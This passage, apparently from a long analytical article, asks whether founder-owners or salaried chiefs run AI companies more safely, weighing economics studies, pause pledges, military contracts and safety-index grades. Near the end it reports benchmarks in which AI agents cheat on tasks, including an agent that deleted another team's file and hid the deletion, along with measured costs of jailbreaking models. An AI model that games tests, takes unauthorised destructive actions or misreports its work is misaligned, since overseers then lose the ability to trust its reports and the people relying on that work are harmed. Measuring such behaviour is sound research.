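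N × b > c

but a self-interested owner with a fraction α of the company wants it only if

b > α × c

A $1 billion safety measure worth $1 to each of 8 billion people would bring $8 billion in benefits. Musk would pay about $364 million of the cost through his shares if SpaceX took the measure, while Pichai would pay only about $200,000 if Alphabet did. Each would get just $1 of the benefit, so self-interest alone would lead both men to refuse it.

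In this model, an owner's interests match society's only if he owns 1/N of the company, about one eight-billionth. Pichai's small stake makes him easier to persuade than Musk, but it is still more than a million times too large. The model leaves out conscience, reputation and the law, which have to make up the difference for both salaried leaders and founder-owners. It also assumes that everyone benefits equally, but a leader who thought an AI disaster might kill his own family would have a much larger b.

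### Injuries before and after a buyout

Private equity firms often buy a listed company, take it off the stock market and sell it some years later. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020) linked 244 such buyouts of listed US companies between 1997 and 2007 to injury records from 13,452 workplaces. After the buyouts, yearly injuries fell by 0.74 to 1 per 100 employees, or 11% to 15%, compared with similar workplaces. The improvement appeared in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth. Inspectors who arrived without warning also found fewer violations, so the new owners probably weren't just reporting fewer injuries.

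Injuries didn't fall after buyouts of companies that were already private. If new owners alone made workplaces safer, those companies should have improved too, so leaving the stock market may have helped the public ones. But the private group had only 2,051 workplaces, which may be too few to show a modest improvement.

The earnings pressure that Caskey and Ozel linked to injuries could explain the difference. A former private equity executive told Cohn and colleagues that the owners sometimes planned for lower profits in the first two years, and that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment". Injuries also fell more at companies that many analysts had followed before the buyout, which seems to conflict with the evidence linking analysts to safer workplaces.

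An earlier draft, *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety* (2018), linked the improvement to relief from short-term market pressure. By 2020 the researchers called that conclusion speculative. Private equity firms choose which companies to buy, and they change many things at once, including debt and how closely managers monitor the work.

*Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) found a similar pattern in American coal mines. Safety got worse under listed owners, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most. The trade-off between productivity and safety was sharper where the previous private owner had stronger local ties, perhaps because that owner knew the people who would get hurt. An AI developer, listed or not, has no such ties to most of the people its models could harm.

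If coal mines are a guide, safety work at SpaceX and Anthropic could come under more pressure now that both are listed. The coal and buyout studies can't show how much the special votes held by the two companies' founders would help.

### The person or the contract

Founders and employees may behave differently because they have different incentives, or because different kinds of people end up in the two jobs, which economists call selection. Starting a company is a gamble that cautious people tend to avoid, and the founders who end up running giant companies are those whose gambles succeeded. Musk might be just as bold if he had Nadella's contract. If selection is the main cause, a board that wants more caution has to choose a different leader, because changing the pay package won't be enough.

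To study chief executives' influence separately from their pay, one group of researchers identified where American chief executives had lived between the ages of five and 15, and which of those places had suffered severe floods, hurricanes or earthquakes. Claims Journal (2026) reported that companies whose chiefs grew up amid the worst disasters had about 24% fewer workplace injuries than comparable companies. These childhood experiences came long before the executives' contracts, so pay is unlikely to explain the difference. Hiring could partly explain it, if boards that already care about safety prefer such people. Zhang (2025), in *Essays on Corporate Social Responsibility*, found that chiefs with broad, transferable management skills also ran safer workplaces.

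In the buyouts, by contrast, injuries fell less at companies where the new owners replaced the chief executive, so the improvement can't have depended on finding a more careful leader. Character and shareholdings probably both matter, but the recall study can't separate their effects because the founders differed from other chief executives in both.

In AI, Hassabis and Suleyman could in principle help to separate the effect of a founder's temperament from the effect of pay, since both are employees with a founder's temperament. But there are only two of them, and their contracts are secret.

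### Rare harm to strangers

Recalls and workplace injuries are common enough to count, but the worst AI accidents would be rare. If each of ten developers had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, the first would happen after about ten years on average. Even if one kind of pay doubled the risk, researchers would need many decades of data to detect the difference. Companies can also learn from frequent small accidents, but an AI developer might get no warning before a large one.

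Food makers and factory owners also pay for part of the harm they cause. A recall costs the company sales, and an injured worker may claim compensation. This gives a founder with a large stake a financial reason to be careful, but the reason weakens when the damage could exceed the company's value. If one of Anthropic's models caused $5 trillion of damage, about four times the company's value on its first day of trading, its shareholders could lose no more than that value, and other people would bear the rest. Limited liability would protect Amodei from most of the damage, much as it protected bank shareholders in 2008.

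The bank and carbon studies are therefore better guides to catastrophic AI risk than the recall study, though neither is about accidents. The recall and injury studies are more relevant to everyday failures, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, because customers complain and sue over such failures.

Governments could make companies pay for more of the harm they cause, but current penalties are often small. *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* covers 1,916 US companies from 2000 to 2018. It reports an average penalty for violations of $148,000 per company a year, which is less than the value of the next monthly portion of stock Alphabet will pay Pichai.

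Personal fines may not solve the problem either. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) showed that where harmful conduct is profitable, pay contracts often undermine penalties, including those aimed at managers. For example, a regulator might threaten an executive with a $1 million fine for a reckless launch that would earn the company $50 million. The board could offer the executive a $2 million bonus for the launch, and both the executive and the shareholders would still profit. For the fine to work, the regulator would also have to monitor the executive's pay.

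## What each group did when safety cost money or time

Almost every leader of an AI company says that safety matters, so what they have given up for it is better evidence of sincerity than what they have promised. Suppose half of all leaders are sincere, meaning they would sacrifice profit for safety. If 95% of the sincere leaders and 80% of the others promise to be careful, a promise raises the chance that a leader is sincere from 50% to only 54%. If 40% of the sincere leaders and 5% of the others would give up a large contract over safety, seeing a leader do so raises the chance from 50% to 89%.

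The percentages are invented, but the reasoning applies to real cases. A careful decision is strong evidence that a leader cares about safety only if someone indifferent to safety would rarely have made it. The evidence is much weaker if the decision took little money or time, or had some other benefit.

### A late report and a late model

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days. It had promised the White House in 2023 to publish safety reports on significant new models, and made further promises of openness at a 2024 summit in Seoul. But it published its first report on the model on 16 April, three weeks after the release, and outside researchers complained that the report contained little about dangerous capabilities. Google replied that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model beforehand. That August, 60 British parliamentarians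 signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

If Google had finished its tests, it skipped a precaution that required only the time to write up the results. Elon Musk's xAI did worse, releasing Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and publishing no safety report until 20 August, six weeks later. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this reckless. The day before the launch, xAI had been deleting antisemitic posts by an earlier version of Grok, some of which praised Hitler. The company later apologised and blamed a faulty update.

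Google's delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026 looks more careful at first. Sundar Pichai told developers in May that the model would arrive the next month. In June, Google moved the target to July to collect more feedback from early testers, according to IT之家's *消息称谷歌Gemini 3.5 Pro发布时间推迟至7月，旨在优化模型性能* (2026). The model still had no release date on 30 July, although Google had released three smaller models in the meantime (Park, 2026, *Google Drops Three Gemini Models, But 3.5 Pro Is Still MIA*).

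Google seems to have delayed the model because it was weak at writing code. 凤凰网科技's *编程能力不达标，谷歌推迟发布旗舰大模型Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's interviews with ten current and former employees. Google changed the training data in late June, but the results were disappointing. The employees also blamed the number of internal groups with a say in a launch, which is large because Google builds Gemini into Search, Maps and YouTube.

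Google was also discussing Gemini 3.5 Pro's capabilities and industry safety standards with the US government. Those talks could have added to the delay, but none of the reports gives them as a reason for it. It is therefore a mistake to count the delay as a case of a salaried leader waiting for safety reasons.

The delay gives some idea of what waiting can cost. Alphabet's shares fell 4.4% on the news, according to TechNews' *Gemini 3.5 Pro 傳延後數月發布，Alphabet 股價挫 4.4%* (2026). A fall of that size would have reduced the value of Pichai's existing shares by about $32 million. But investors were reacting to a weak model as well as a late one. If Google had announced that Gemini was too capable to release safely, investors would have learned that Google was ahead, and the price might have fallen less or even risen.

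### Military contracts

In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge against AI weapons, which removed an obstacle to military work. Five months later the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Human rights groups criticised Google's change of policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

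In early 2026 Anthropic gave up its Defense Department contract after the department demanded unrestricted use of Claude. Dario Amodei refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The contract was small compared with Anthropic's sales, which were running at about $14 billion a year. The department also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which was a larger danger because it threatened the company's business with other military contractors. The refusal also helped a competitor, as OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within days.

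A leader who didn't care about these uses would have had little reason to refuse. Refusing won Anthropic admirers among its customers and staff, but Amodei could hardly have counted on that when the government was threatening him.

The refusal also left most military uses of Claude in place. When interviewers later asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used Claude. He said the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. The index's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". Amodei kept his two limits at some cost, but they allowed more military use than many people would expect from a company with a reputation for caution.

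### Promises to pause

Demis Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause in frontier development if everyone else did too. Anthropic and OpenAI later endorsed having the option to slow down or stop, but no company offered to pause first. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that all these offers depend on rivals in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that outsiders can verify.

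Such offers cost nothing until the other companies agree, but they could still be sincere. Suppose a leader gives a joint pause a value of 3, racing while others pause 2, a race by everybody 1, and pausing alone 0. This leader really does prefer a joint pause to winning the race. If p is the chance that all the rivals will pause, the leader should pause only if

3p > 2p + (1 − p)

which means that p must be more than one half. With four rivals, each 80% likely to pause independently of the others, the chance that all four do so is only 41%. The leader carries on, and so do the rivals if they reason in the same way, although all five would have preferred to stop. Hassabis's conditional support is therefore compatible with a genuine wish for a pause and with no pause ever happening. Reliable inspections would help by making each company surer of the others.

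Mustafa Suleyman told Bloomberg in December 2025 that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape human control, a promise that doesn't depend on what rivals do. Microsoft has also adopted a Humanist AI Code of Conduct. Together with the pause promised in its safety framework, these commitments are stronger on paper than those of most competitors. But Microsoft's own models have trailed the leading ones, so it would lose relatively little by giving one up. It has not announced giving up any model for this reason, so any loss of money or time from the promise is not yet visible.

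In September 2023 Anthropic made a similar commitment, promising to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. In February 2026 it replaced this with a promise to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors were doing. TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that the company was worth around $4 billion when it made the original commitment. Investors valued it at $380 billion in the month it dropped that commitment. If a long pause would have cut Anthropic's value by 10%, keeping the promise would have cost about $400 million in 2023 and $38 billion in 2026.

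Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told *Time* that it would help nobody if the company stopped while its competitors raced ahead. He may be right, since a pause by the most careful developer could let the least careful ones set the pace. But the same argument was available in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Outsiders most needed the commitment in the cases where it would be hardest to keep, and Anthropic now has the most freedom to continue in those cases.

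Other developers also retreated from safety commitments. The index's reviewers judged that Google had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, that OpenAI had made some requirements depend on competitors' behaviour, and that Meta had backslid. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a voluntary system starting to erode before governments had replaced it. One of these companies has a salaried chief executive and three have founders in charge. Competition between them explains the retreat better than how they pay their leaders.

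### Anthropic's critics

Anthropic has faced especially sharp criticism because it warns about the danger more than most developers do. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees publicly supported parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

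Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities in biology and cybersecurity.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and also cited the abandoned pause commitment. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Some signers were safety researchers and others want AI to advance faster, so they can't all have wanted the same remedy.

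The critics and the company are partly answering different questions, since Anthropic can have better safeguards than its rivals and still take a risk that its own staff consider enormous. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* made a related complaint about money, noting that Anthropic confidentially filed to go public on 1 June, about a week after closing a $65 billion funding round. Amodei usually answers that careful people should be at the frontier and that staying there requires money. That argument can justify almost any amount of fundraising, so it needs support from cases where Anthropic used its position to do something a less careful company would not have done.

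### Holding back a finished model

Claude Mythos Preview is the best candidate for such a case. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. It had found thousands of them across nearly every major operating system and web browser, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations so they could fix their software first.

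Anthropic began selling a model of the same class to everyone about two months later. Nobody outside the company knows how much revenue it gave up, and the restriction also helped it commercially by bringing publicity, building relationships with large customers and reducing the risk of blame for a serious attack. Epoch AI, a research group, later found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice, so the danger may have been somewhat smaller than the announcement suggested.

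Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and June, probably mainly because its sales were growing fast. Still, a developer can evidently withhold its best model for two months without losing investors' support, at least when investors can see that the model is strong and expect a version for sale soon.

The US government then made voluntary restraint harder to identify. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with added safeguards in June, and within days the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. Officials evidently thought Anthropic's own precautions were not enough, though they later lifted the restrictions. OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). It released the model publicly on 9 July. Because the government had asked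 for the limited preview, the delay is not evidence that Sam Altman would have waited on his own, though he might have.

By December a White House task force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposed law requiring government approval before a model's release as a formal version of what the administration already does. As officials gain more say over when a model can go on sale, its release date becomes less useful as evidence about the person running the company.

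### Harm that companies already knew about

Meta and xAI neglected precautions against familiar dangers. According to a January 2026 Reuters report, New Mexico alleged in documents filed in its lawsuit against Meta that Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' use of AI companions after safety staff warned that the chatbots could engage in sexual conversations. Meta said the state had picked the documents selectively. The company suspended teenagers' access to the companions that month.

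In March, a jury in the same case ordered Meta to pay $375 million, mainly over the safety of children on Facebook and Instagram. That is about two thirds of one day's revenue, and Zuckerberg's share through his stock was about $51 million. If the allegation about the chatbots is accurate, Zuckerberg, a founder with 61% of the votes, overruled his safety staff when the precaution was cheap and the victims were Meta's own users.

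In late 2025 and early 2026, users of xAI's Grok generated sexualised images of real people, including children. The company first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. It then blocked Grok from undressing people in photographs, as regulators in several countries opened investigations. Other developers had blocked such requests from the beginning. The index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions.

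Google and OpenAI also face lawsuits over users who died or harmed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Courts have not decided most of these claims, but the lawsuits are a reason not to assume that only Meta and xAI released products before understanding what those products could do to vulnerable users.

### Which careful decisions count

| Decision | Leader | Cost to the company | Would an indifferent leader have done the same? |
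|---|---|---|---|
| Google delays Gemini 3.5 Pro | Salaried | Months of sales and a fall in the share price | Yes, because the model was weak at coding |
| Hassabis supports a joint pause | Salaried | Nothing so far | Quite possibly |
| Suleyman promises to abandon an uncontrollable system | Salaried | Nothing so far | Quite possibly |
| OpenAI limits the GPT-5.6 preview | Founder with no direct stake | A short delay | Yes, because the government asked |
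| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview | Founder-owner | About two months of wider sales | Possibly, for publicity and to avoid blame |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's demand | Founder-owner | A contract worth up to $200m and possibly more | Probably not |

Both decisions that look careful and costly came from Anthropic. Musk and Zuckerberg are also founders and have nothing comparable on the list, so the two decisions don't show that founders in general are more willing to give up money or time for safety. Pichai and Nadella may also have made expensive decisions that nobody outside their companies has heard about. A large company can quietly cancel a risky product, whereas Anthropic has a commercial reason to publicise its restraint, because its reputation for safety helps it sell to businesses.

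### What the ratings measure

Ratings cover more of a company's behaviour than a few famous cases do. For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey until 3 June. The evidence covered 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test a model before release and how well a company protects whistleblowers, grouped into six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six results to get an overall score on the American scale, where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

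| Company | Leader when graded | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | Altman | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis, under Pichai | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
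| xAI | Musk | 0.65 | F | D- | D | F | F |

The other four companies were Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from China, which scored between 0.47 and 0.88, and Mistral from France, which came last with 0.33.

Microsoft didn't qualify for the index because the institute chose companies mainly by how their models ranked in public comparisons. Satya Nadella and Suleyman therefore have no grade, and Google is the only one of the five American companies with a salaried chief executive. It came third, with founder-led companies above and below it. The four founder-led companies averaged 1.73, slightly below Google's 2.01, but the gap between Anthropic and xAI was about seven times as large.

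A score also depends on what a company discloses, and xAI didn't return the survey. The institute can't check private claims, and it admits that it may undervalue safety culture and other qualities that outsiders find hard to observe. A cautious but secretive company could get a worse grade than a reckless one that publishes long reports. The institute also campaigns for stronger limits on AI, though the outside experts decided the grades.

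No company scored higher than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. So although their leaders differed, all the companies fell well short of what the experts wanted.

### Differences inside one company

Direct tests of models don't depend on what companies choose to publish. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker that measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its test gives each model 25 ordinary tasks in 11 simulated environments. In one task, an agent that was supposed to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

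| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the others from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

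Google's best and worst models in the table are 55 percentage points apart, which is more than the gap between OpenAI's best model and Grok. Google's salaried leaders would look much better than Musk if judged only by Gemini 4 Neon, and worse if judged only by Gemini 3.8 Flash. Pichai's contract was the same for both models, so it can't explain the difference.

Training methods are a more likely explanation. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that cheating depends substantially on how a developer trains a model, not just on how capable the model is. A leader can still influence the result by giving staff time to fix a problem before release, but much of it depends on choices that engineers make for each model and that Pichai or Musk may never hear about.

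The ranking also changes with the test. Every model that the British institute examined cheated on its cybersecurity tasks. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. With 475 runs of each model, a gap that small could be due to chance. The models were also older than those in Gray Swan's table.

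Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI committee that can delay a release, co-founded Gray Swan. This connection is not evidence that anyone adjusted the results, but outsiders can't repeat the test exactly because Gray Swan keeps its questions private to stop developers from training on them.

A third comparison measured how well models resist people who want help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to defeat each model's protections reliably. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack FAR.AI ran, and it found no general method of defeating them for less than about $14,000. The weakest models were Grok 4.5, from a company whose founder has full control, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from a company with a salaried leader. The estimated cost differed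 more than a hundredfold between the strongest and weakest models.

### Whether ownership explains the pattern

Five graded companies are too few to show whether salaried leaders are more careful. If ranks were random, Google would have a one in five chance of coming first and the same chance of coming last. Either result would therefore have been weak evidence, and Google came in the middle.

With Microsoft added, the comparison would still be too small to pass the usual statistical test, even if Google and Microsoft took the top two places. Two of the six companies would have salaried leaders, and those two could hold 15 possible pairs of ranks. The probability of their taking the top two places by chance would therefore be 1/15, or 6.7%. Researchers usually want less than 5% before they treat a result as more than chance.

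The index fits better if founders whom a board can dismiss are separated from founders who can outvote everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose boards can dismiss their founders, came first and second. Google came third. Meta and xAI, whose founders can outvote everyone else, came fourth and fifth. This order is consistent with unchecked control being worse for safety than either employment or shared control. But two particular companies would take the last two places by chance one time in ten, and it is easy to find a division that fits five results after seeing them.

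There are also other explanations for the same ranking:

- **Mission.** The founders of Anthropic and OpenAI set them up with safety as a stated purpose, so they attracted staff who care about it. Google bought a laboratory with similar concerns, while Meta and xAI started with different aims.
- **Culture.** Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with a departing critic. The index's reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising it.
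- **Market position.** Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which want reliable models. xAI started later than its rivals and had more reason to hurry.
- **Law.** The same American officials intervened in releases by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, which made two differently governed companies behave more alike.

Founders' existing attitudes could also explain both how they set up their companies and how they handled safety. Amodei and his co-founders created Anthropic's trust because they were already worried about dangerous AI. The same worry could have led them to give up the Pentagon contract, even if the trust had no influence on that decision. Musk chose to keep control of SpaceX, and someone who prefers to keep control may also dislike having a safety team tell them to wait.

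Comparing a company with its own past would remove some of these problems, since its founders and mission stay much the same. SpaceX and Anthropic both went public after the index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the summer grades describe them just before they had public shareholders. If both companies' grades fell over the next few editions while OpenAI's did not, stock market pressure would be a plausible reason. New laws and more capable models could still affect the result, and xAI's grade could not fall much further.
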